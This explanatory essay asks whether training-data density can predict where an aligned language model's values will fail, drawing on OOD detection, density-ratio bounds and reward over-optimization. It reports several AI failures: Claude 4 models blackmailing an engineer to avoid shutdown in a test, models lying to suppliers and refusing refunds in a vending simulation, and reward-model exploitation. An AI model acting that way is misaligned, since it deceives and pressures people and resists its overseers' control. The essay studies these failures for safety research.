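# Can training data density tell us where a model's values will generalize?

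## What does it mean to ask whether data density predicts a model's values?

A large language model is a neural network that first learns to continue text. Its developers then give it further training, called alignment training, to instil particular values. A value here means a stable tendency in behaviour, such as telling the truth or refusing to help with harm, whether or not the model has inner experience. Alignment training can show a model good behaviour in only a limited set of situations, and people go on to use the model in many others. Data density measures how much training data lies near a given situation. If trained values tend to fail where the data is thin, developers could identify those situations in advance and watch the model more closely there.

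Suppose a model learned its good behaviour in short chats, where users typed requests and training rewarded honest and harmless answers. A company now puts this model in charge of its accounts. The model reads invoices, writes to suppliers and moves money for weeks, and nobody checks each step. Every day it has a chance to save the company $4,000 by telling a supplier a small lie, a choice it never faced in the training chats.

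Arrangements like this already exist. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Each of the 15 businesses had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the company gave three leading models $500 and a vending machine for a simulated year. All three lied to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old distributor's prices. The developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained little about supplier negotiations.

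### Three distributions of inputs

A distribution of inputs is the range of situations a model might be given and how often each comes up. Three such distributions matter here.

During pretraining the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this collection as a mixture of sources:

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

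Each $P_j$ is one source, such as web forums or computer code, and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the whole. Outsiders, and often the developers too, know little about the exact mixture, so it is hard to say which later uses it covers. Alignment training comes next and uses a much smaller distribution of prompts paired with example answers, preferences between answers, or rewards. After deployment, the model receives inputs from a third distribution, $Q$, which depends on what people use it for.

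An input can be common in one of these and missing from another, so whether it is new to the model depends on which one we mean. For example, emails between bookkeepers and suppliers are probably common in the pretraining data, but the chat-trained model's alignment training included almost none of them, and the model receives hundreds in its new job.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced a real failure to a mismatch of this sort. In a fictional test where they worked as agents and called tools by themselves, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless came from chats without agentic tool use, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used in chats. The researchers hypothesise that where alignment training gives too little coverage,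 the model falls back on what it learned to expect in pretraining. For a story about an AI facing shutdown, those expectations probably come from science fiction. Two results give the hypothesis some support. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, misbehaviour was significantly more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

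Training and use differ in more than the words of a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts interaction protocols and goals as part of the deployment distribution, and says this distribution keeps shifting because a model's outputs change what its users type next. The bookkeeping model differs from its chat training on each point. It calls tools, works towards a profit, and receives replies that depend on the emails it sent the week before.

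### How to say that an input is near the data

Density is always defined over some chosen space. The simplest space is a single number, such as the amount of an invoice. Suppose the training data contains invoices between $50 and $500, most of them around $200. Density is high at $200, low at $480, and zero at $2 million. The support of the distribution is the region where density is above zero, which here is $50 to $500. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. OOD inputs can still fall inside the support. For example, if a new customer's invoices are all about $480, they come from a different distribution, even though the training data includes a few invoices of that size.

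Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is harder to identify for text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos. A small model trained only on those stories has seen essentially no typos, so a story with typos inserted lies outside the support of its training data. The paper uses this toy setting because true OOD data is hard to define for a model with massive pretraining. *OODBench* (2026) reports the same problem for models that handle both images and text. Researchers used to train a classifier on a fixed list of categories and test it on a category outside the list, but nobody can list all the categories in a large sample of the open web.

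Researchers usually measure the distance between texts in an embedding space. A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which serve as the coordinates of a point. "Please pay the invoice" and "kindly settle this bill" share no words, but a good embedding puts them close together. One can then count the training examples near a new input or measure the distance to the nearest ones. Different networks, and different layers of the same network, give different spaces, so an input can be close to the training data in one space and far from it in another.

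Researchers mostly judge a detector of unfamiliar inputs by two numbers, AUROC and the false positive rate. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive case (here, an unfamiliar input) scores above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three unfamiliar inputs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two familiar ones 0.5 and 0.2. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The false positive rate is the share of familiar or harmless inputs that the detector flags by mistake, and it depends on the threshold for flagging. If the detector flags everything above 0.45, it wrongly flags one of the two familiar inputs, a rate of 50%.

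### Two claims and four outcomes

The idea that density predicts values contains two claims: trained values fail where alignment data is sparse, and they hold where it is dense. Either claim could be true without the other, so an alarm that goes off at low density can end up in four situations.

| | Values hold | Values fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dense coverage | No alarm, and no need for one | No alarm, and a missed failure |
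| Sparse coverage | False alarm | Correct alarm |

The Claude 4 story fits both claims. The values mostly held in ordinary chat, where training coverage was dense, and sometimes failed in agentic work, where it was sparse. Much evidence also shows that ordinary performance suffers away from the training data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that language models can degrade abruptly under severe shifts, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. But this is evidence about competence, not values. A bookkeeping model that misreads a Finnish invoice has made a mistake, but if it reads the invoice correctly and then lies about it, it has failed in a value even though its competence carried over.

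In the same Anthropic experiments, dense coverage did not always work. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their own tests, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never used the unethical way, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled new answers with extra instructions in the prompt that made the assistant more likely to reason about its ethics, and removed those instructions before training. With the best version of this data, the rate dropped to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset was cut to 8,000 transcripts, so quantity does not explain the difference. Because both datasets used the same kind of scenario, a density score computed from the inputs alone would hardly have differed between them.

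Values can also hold where the training data looks sparse. The most efficient dataset in the study consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the tests, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these chats worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of near copies, and it worked better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic describes a similar result on its Alignment Science Blog. After a preparatory training stage that it calls MSM, alignment training on simple one-turn conversations improved the behaviour of a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced.

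The researchers did not measure density in these experiments. They judged scenarios to be "near" or "far" by how alike they look. A chat about a user's temptation to get around an auditor might well be close to the blackmail scenario in a space that represents moral structure. A defender of the density hypothesis can therefore reply that the exceptions would disappear if distance were measured in the right space. That may be true, but the reply is useful only if we can choose the space before seeing which values failed.

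### Three tasks

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three tasks as one: detecting that an input is unfamiliar, predicting that the model will behave badly on it, and predicting which value the model will act on.

A detector can be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and bad at predicting bad behaviour. In the five-input example above, the detector had an AUROC of 0.83 for unfamiliarity. If the model misbehaves on exactly two of those inputs, the ones with scores of 0.4 and 0.5, then the misbehaviours score above the harmless inputs in only two of six pairs. The same scores therefore give an AUROC of 0.33 for predicting misbehaviour, which is worse than guessing. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists accuracy on OOD inputs as a measure of generalization, and the AUROC of an OOD detector as a separate measure of whether a system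 can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Good detection results are often presented as if they settled how well a model generalizes. Unfamiliarity and bad behaviour do sometimes go together. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples, is strongly related to distance from the fine-tuning data.

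Predicting which value a model will act on takes more than a warning that the situation is unusual. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds, but it also considered price-fixing with its competitors about thirty times and rejected it every time. The setting was equally strange for honest dealing and for refusing to fix prices, so a single density number for the situation could not have predicted that the model would keep to only the second.

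Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, study a version of this problem directly. They fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, for 49 values, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. The measurements came from scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If adherence to some value moves from $a$ to $a'$, the score is

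$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5. A score of −1 means the model no longer follows the value at all. The team then tried to predict these scores before training from how similar two values are. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had almost no predictive power, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations, taken from examples of the values in use, reached 0.45. The ceiling for any symmetric similarity measure on this task is about 0.89, so a good deal remains unexplained. Because the method averages over many scenarios, it can suggest that training on one value will shift another, but not which inputs will show the shift.

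### Is "near the training data" a usable idea for text?

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Seth Herd argues that dividing inputs into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because it also matters how far an input is from the training data and in which direction. Herd compares the training data to an island and uses a network that recognizes forks as an example. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is out at sea because it is far from everything in training. Herd says the same of training a chatbot and hoping it generalizes to running the world. If the network was trained on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay. It has training data all around it in material, shape and viewing angle, but it is new on the one dimension that matters, the number of tines. If the network saw only forks with three and five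 tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, a gap surrounded by training data.

An alarm based on training data density may miss a new situation that closely resembles the training data. For example, an email to a supplier can match the training chats in topic, tone and length, and differ only in that a lie would be profitable and nobody would notice it. That one difference may barely change a distance summed over thousands of dimensions.

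Herd proposes adding such decisions to the training set, with as much variety as possible. A commenter replied that Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model had become more aware of being tested, which Herd called bad news. The account by Kutasov and colleagues is also discouraging. After training on the synthetic test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios.

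Another commenter doubted the premise, arguing that distance makes sense for a function of real numbers, but that it is unclear what shape a distribution over token sequences has or which of its dimensions matter. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, seemed tautological to this commenter because out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are just inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. That objection seems fair against perplexity as a definition of unfamiliarity, but weaker against perplexity as a predictor of bad behaviour, since we can test whether models behave worse on texts they predict poorly. Perplexity also doesn't always reflect unfamiliarity, because generative models sometimes assign high likelihood to data quite unlike their training set.

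Herd conceded that nobody really knows how to describe these spaces, but said they include abstract dimensions such as honesty. However, a network has probably also learned something like "honesty when someone can tell". If someone could tell whether the network was honest in every training example, both tendencies fit the examples equally well, and adding more of the same kind raises the density without distinguishing between them.

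According to another comment, a two-dimensional map is misleading about spaces with thousands of dimensions. On Herd's map, a short walk from the middle of the bay may well end on land. In a space with 8,000 dimensions, a short step in a random direction almost certainly ends deep at sea. High dimensionality also affects Herd's remedy. Stretching the range of the training data by 10% along each of 100 independent dimensions multiplies the volume to fill by $1.1^{100}$, or roughly 14,000, so the same amount of data is spread 14,000 times more thinly. Real embeddings do not vary independently in every direction, which softens the effect by an amount that depends on the model.

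*Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment* holds that training gives developers good statistics on typical inputs and that it is "straightforward" to flag out-of-distribution inputs and pause the model. It is easy to build a detector that flags some inputs, but with a false positive rate of 1%, a company that handles a million harmless requests a day would pause the model 10,000 times a day unnecessarily. The detector would also miss cases where the model's values fail on familiar-looking input. The essay's ideal is to train the model itself to pause, but pausing would then be another trained behaviour that has to generalize to strange inputs.

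The essay expects failures far from the training data to be mild because it conjectures that behaviour there is "essentially random or undirected". On this view, a strange input might produce chaotic behaviour but is unlikely to produce a plan. The blackmail cases are evidence against this. When Claude 4 models went wrong in a setting that their alignment training had barely covered, they found the compromising emails, worked out who had the power to stop the shutdown, and wrote that person a threat.

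## What can theory promise about behaviour where training data is sparse?

Statistics offers one limited guarantee. If a model rarely fails on its training distribution, and no input is much more common in use than it was in training, then the model will rarely fail in use. The second condition is the main difficulty, because with inputs as varied as text, some can be enormously more common in use than they were in training.

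### The density ratio bound

Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in alignment training and $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ its probability in use. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on that input, which here is 1 if the model acts against the intended value and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average loss is a failure rate. The density ratio is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

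An input with $w = 20$ is twenty times more common in use than it was in training. If every input that occurs in use had some probability in training, we can multiply and divide by $p_{\text{train}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell] = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,\ell] \le B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell].$$

The last step replaces every ratio by the largest one, $B$, which is allowed because the loss is never negative.

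Suppose the bookkeeping model fails on 0.1% of inputs from its training distribution, and $B = 100$. Its failure rate on the new job is then at most 10%. The rate reaches 10% if all the failures are on one kind of email that made up 0.1% of training and makes up 10% of the new job, but it stays at 0.1% if the failures are on emails that are equally common in both.

For inputs outside the support of the training distribution, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero, so no finite $B$ exists. If 3% of the inputs in use lie outside the support and the ratio is at most 100 on the rest, the bound on the failure rate rises to 13%, because the model might fail on all the unsupported inputs. If all the inputs lie outside the support, the bound is 100%.

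The 0.1% is itself hard to establish. It is the failure rate on fresh inputs from the training distribution, not on the examples the model trained on. A developer who tests 3,000 fresh prompts and sees no failures can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 0.1%. To promise a failure rate below 0.1% in use with $B = 100$, the developer would need a rate below 0.001% on the training distribution. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 300,000 fresh prompts with no failures.

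The ratio for a prompt also has to be estimated, usually by training a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs seen in use, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability $c$ of coming from use, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$, so a probability of 0.99 means a ratio of 99. These estimates are least reliable where training examples are scarce, which is where the ratios are largest.

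The derivation also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right response to any given input does not. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) express this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* as a single conditional distribution $P(y \mid x)$ that gives the correct answers both in training and afterwards. For values, the assumption can fail even when the wording of the prompts stays the same. Suppose one in a thousand people who typed "I'm locked out, please reset my password" during training was a thief, but half of the people who type it after deployment are. The prompt may be exactly as common as before, with a ratio of 1, but resetting the password, which was nearly always right in training, is now wrong half the time.

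### Losing the guarantee does not predict failure

When the ratio is large, the bound gives a weak guarantee or none, but that does not imply that the model will fail. It may have learned a rule that is correct well beyond its data.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of accurate extrapolation. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so it can only represent functions made of straight pieces joined at corners. The function $|x|$ is two straight pieces with one corner. A ReLU network trained on an interval around that corner recovers the function and extrapolates with essentially no error, however far away the input is. For this to happen, the network must be able to represent the true rule, and the data must single it out. The same kind of network could represent a sawtooth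 with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it doesn't get the other forty-seven right.

We can't check either condition for human values. Models with the same training loss can also generalize differently, as *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses.

A bound designed for safety training has the same one-way character. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 "cunning" questions, such as whether one can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. They wanted to know whether practice at seeing through odd wording would help against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a misleading frame. Their simplified model splits a prompt's representation into meaning and surface form. A wrapper changes only the surface, and on average moves the representation by at most

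$$D \le \rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the surface change, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that change and the surface directions that varied during training. $\mathcal{E}$ is the training error, while $\kappa$ and $\mu$ measure how much the training data varied in surface form and in meaning. $L$ is the model's sensitivity to directions that training never varied. At full overlap, $\alpha$ is zero and only the first term remains, which low training error keeps small. When $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, the first term vanishes and the bound becomes $\rho L$. The training data does not control $L$, so it might be large or small. Low overlap therefore means, in the paper's words, "not guaranteed by this training data".

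The experiments fit this reading, although the researchers did not measure the angles and so did not test the formula. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model safety training on 5,000 examples, none of them jailbreaks. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, a guard model flagged its answers to 83% of attacks both before and after this training. The cunning questions were not meant to cover jailbreaks either, and under 1% of them were about safety, but training on them alone lowered the rate to 72%. On another benchmark, Strata-Sword, the same safety training lowered the rate from 59% to 38%, or to 25% when the cunning questions came first.

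Outside language, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to separate harmful shifts from benign ones, where the inputs change but accuracy does not fall. They study networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. A detector that compares only the inputs raises an alarm at both. Their detector briefly retrains the network's output stage to contradict its predictions on a new batch, while training it to stay correct on familiar labelled rows. If the contradiction interferes little with the familiar rows, the detector raises an alarm. On 14 datasets it matched or beat 15 other methods at catching harmful shifts, and it had the best trade-off on benign ones.

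The accompanying theory is weaker than the results. The proof that the signal separates shifted from familiar batches covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it, although the mechanism behind the proof was measurable on nine of them. A second result limits the false alarm rate to $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is now the chosen alarm level and $K$ is the number of familiar calibration batches. With a level of 5% and 99 batches, the limit is 6%. This result requires all settings to be fixed in advance, but the researchers used known shifted data to help choose learning rates for the main comparison.

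### In high dimensions almost every input is far from the data

Dividing each axis of a space into ten equal intervals gives 10 cells for one axis, 100 for two, and $10^{20}$ for twenty. With twenty axes, a training set of ten trillion examples can occupy at most one cell in ten million. If inputs are spread evenly, a new one will almost certainly land in an empty cell. The embedding spaces of language models have thousands of axes.

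Two random points in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 4.1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Most training examples are therefore at nearly the same large distance from any new input, and the nearest one is hardly closer than the rest.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiments in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall between the training examples, even when both come from the same distribution. "Between" is usually taken to mean inside the convex hull, the region enclosed by a rubber sheet stretched tightly around all the training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason, which is that the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near their boundary. Trimming 5%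 of the width from each side of a 100-dimensional cube leaves $0.9^{100}$, or 0.003%, of its volume. A detector for inputs outside the hull would therefore flag nearly everything, including the many inputs that models handle well.

High dimension also makes the bound on the failure rate useless, even when the shift is mild. Suppose prompts have 50 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time in training and 60% of the time in use. A prompt with all 50 features is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, times as common in use as in training. With a training failure rate of 0.1%, the bound is therefore 910%. But prompts with ratios this high are extremely rare, and a typical prompt in use is only around 3 times as common there as in training.

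A different inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, averages the squared ratios instead of taking the largest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell^2]}.$$

In this example the average squared ratio is $1.04^{50}$, or 7.1, so the failure rate in use is at most $\sqrt{7.1 \times 0.001}$, about 8.4%. This restores the guarantee, but it assumes that the features are independent and that we know the shifts exactly, and neither is true for real prompts.

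The grid count also shows how much data a network needs to fit a curved function. A straight piece of width $h$ misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $h^2$. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the pieces must be about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ wide along every axis, so Rocha and colleagues count roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ of them in $d$ dimensions. For an error of 0.01 that is $10^d$ pieces, as many as there are cells in the grid above. Where examples are sparse, the pieces stay large and run straight across any curves in the true function.

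These problems are less severe if the data lies near a low-dimensional surface. For example, a set of payment reminders might vary only in the amount owed, the number of days late and the tone. An embedding may represent each reminder with 4,000 numbers, but the reminders still lie on a three-dimensional surface. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, so 100,000 examples would average 100 per cell. Measurements suggest that language models' representations have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates.

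How reassuring this is depends on whether new inputs stay on the surface. If no reminder in training included an opportunity to profit by lying, a reminder that does may be off the surface, in a direction where there is no data.

### What networks do far from their data

The bounds do not constrain a network's behaviour where it has no training data. Real networks still follow patterns there, and researchers have found two that seem to contradict each other.

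Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU classifiers almost always become very confident far from their data. A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever, so the gap between the scores of two classes usually keeps growing. If the scores are $2x$ and $x$, the first class gets a probability of 73% at $x = 1$ and 99.995% at $x = 10$, whether or not anything at $x = 10$ justifies the higher confidence.

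 The 2023 experiments by Kang and colleagues point the other way. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift toward a constant, which for a classifier is the overall mix of labels in training. They saw this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Their explanation is that the weights and training representations mostly occupied the same few directions. Unfamiliar inputs matched those directions poorly, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output. The researchers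 found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and did not claim to know in general when the drift occurs.

Later work supports parts of this mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also observes that unfamiliar images lie closer to the origin of a network's feature space. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives that a network's average output for unfamiliar classes is maximally uncertain under idealized conditions late in training.

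Rocha and colleagues argue that some networks extrapolate in a straight line while others fall back on a constant. A network with an unbounded numerical output and no normalization continues along its last linear piece. One they trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000. Classifiers with bounded outputs, normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs tend to fall back on a constant. Language models look more like the second group, but a plausible default can be harder to recognize as a failure than an extreme number.

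Whether the default is safe depends on the training objective. In one of the 2023 experiments, a network could classify an image into one of ten classes or abstain. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. A blind guess scores $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on average, so it is better to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less like the training images. Ordinary classifiers, which had not been trained with abstaining as an option, almost never abstained.

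Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the idea to language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on questions that included some about facts it had not learned in pretraining. They hypothesized that fine-tuning teaches a model a blind guess for such questions, which it reuses on other questions it doesn't know the answer to. In one multiple-choice fine-tuning dataset, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers moved towards the same split, whatever the correct answer was.

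When the researchers instead labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, showed no such trend. Rewards had a similar effect. When a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong answer or abstaining scored −3, the model learned to guess. A random guess among four options averages −1.75 under that scheme, which is better than abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain.

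These experiments are now old, and each model was fine-tuned for a narrow task. Newer work is broadly consistent with their results but doesn't repeat them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones, and cites earlier findings that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in pretraining. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning on new facts is slow and can increase hallucination about facts the model had already learned.

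Neither of the two studies by Kang's teams tested values. If values work the same way, a model's behaviour where training data is sparse would depend on what it learned to do in the few strange situations it saw in training. The blackmail cases suggest another possible default, since Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model fell back on stories from pretraining. We cannot predict from a density score which default a model will follow.

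### Reward models and the pull towards unseen answers

The deployment inputs discussed so far came from people who were not looking for the model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training steers the language model toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The reward model is a network that stands in for human preferences. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, then train the language model to produce answers that it scores highly.

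Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers, all equally good. The reward model was trained on answers like 990 of them, and its scores for these are off by at most 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar, and the errors in their scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The highest-scoring answer will then be unfamiliar more than 99% of the time. Unfamiliar answers are 1% of the candidates, so picking the highest-scoring answer makes them about 100 times more common. A fixed $B$ offers little protection, because optimization raises the density ratio for the answers that the reward model overrates.

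Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this effect. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They counted an answer as unsupported if it contained a token that had almost no probability, given the preceding text, under the distribution of the reward model's training answers. Across three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of supported pairs but only 58–62% of unsupported pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

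Their method, BSPO, changes the value estimates that steer the language model. In reinforcement learning, $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. With $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of that token in the reward model's training data, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

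where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. In practice the threshold is a tiny positive number, because a fitted model rarely gives a probability of exactly zero. The researchers prove that, in the idealized setting, the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. "Best" here means best according to the reward model, which was wrong on about a quarter of supported pairs.

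The main alternative is to use an ensemble of reward models and lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance. If four models score an answer 5, 5, 4 and −2, the first method gives it −2. The second gives it $3 - 0.1 \times 8.5 = 2.15$ when the multiplier is 0.1. But models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake where that data is missing. If all four score a bad answer 5, both methods give it 5.

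In the experiments with a gold model, BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three sizes of proxy, while most of the other methods, including ensembles, eventually raised the proxy's score while lowering the gold score. Dai and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with GPT-4o standing in for human judges. The table gives each model's win rate against the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

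| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble prevented most of the damage but gained little. This is decent evidence that it helps to know what the scorer's training data covers, although the results come from small models and artificial judges.

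Kang and colleagues had reached a similar remedy in 2024 by changing how a reward model scores unfamiliar claims by default. A standard reward model, trained on another model's answers, is exposed to many true statements it can't check, and learns to score unfamiliar claims highly. Kang and colleagues trained theirs on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it was built on. That model's answers on topics it didn't know were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with theirs, and in plot summaries it rose from 54% to 80%.

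Both remedies treat unfamiliar answers as bad without evidence that they are, which makes sense when an optimizer is searching for errors and familiar alternatives exist. They help less with failures that look familiar. A lie to a supplier can consist entirely of ordinary words, each well supported given the words before it. The prompt can also be new, and Dai and colleagues note that the reward model may then be unable to judge any answer reliably.

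## Why do generative models give high likelihood to data unlike their training set?

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to a neural network's training inputs and having the network decline to answer wherever that density is low. Unlike the density ratio, this safeguard needs no data from deployment, so a developer could set it up before release. For a long time, nobody could fit a good density model to data as complex as photographs, until deep generative models made it possible. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) then showed that these models can give higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the kind of data they were trained on. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

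### How a generative model assigns likelihood

A generative model learns a distribution from examples and can then sample from it. Nalisnick and colleagues tested three kinds that calculate the likelihood of an image $x$ in different ways.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts the $D$ numbers in an image one at a time, each from the ones before it:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

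Language models score text in the same way, with tokens in place of pixels.

A flow, such as Glow, is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers $z$. Training adjusts $f$ until these lists look like draws from a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

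The second term, called the volume term, corrects for stretching. If $f$ triples the volume of the neighbourhood around an image, the density at the image is three times the density at the matching $z$.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a random code $z$, so the likelihood it gives an image is an average over all the codes that could have produced that image, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. This integral is usually too hard to compute, so researchers use a lower bound instead.

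To compare images of different sizes, researchers convert likelihoods to bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood. Each colour value has 256 possible levels, so a model that gave every level equal probability would score 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers under a model of dogs and trucks

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained it on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives the average bits per dimension.

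| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar set (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One flat colour | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

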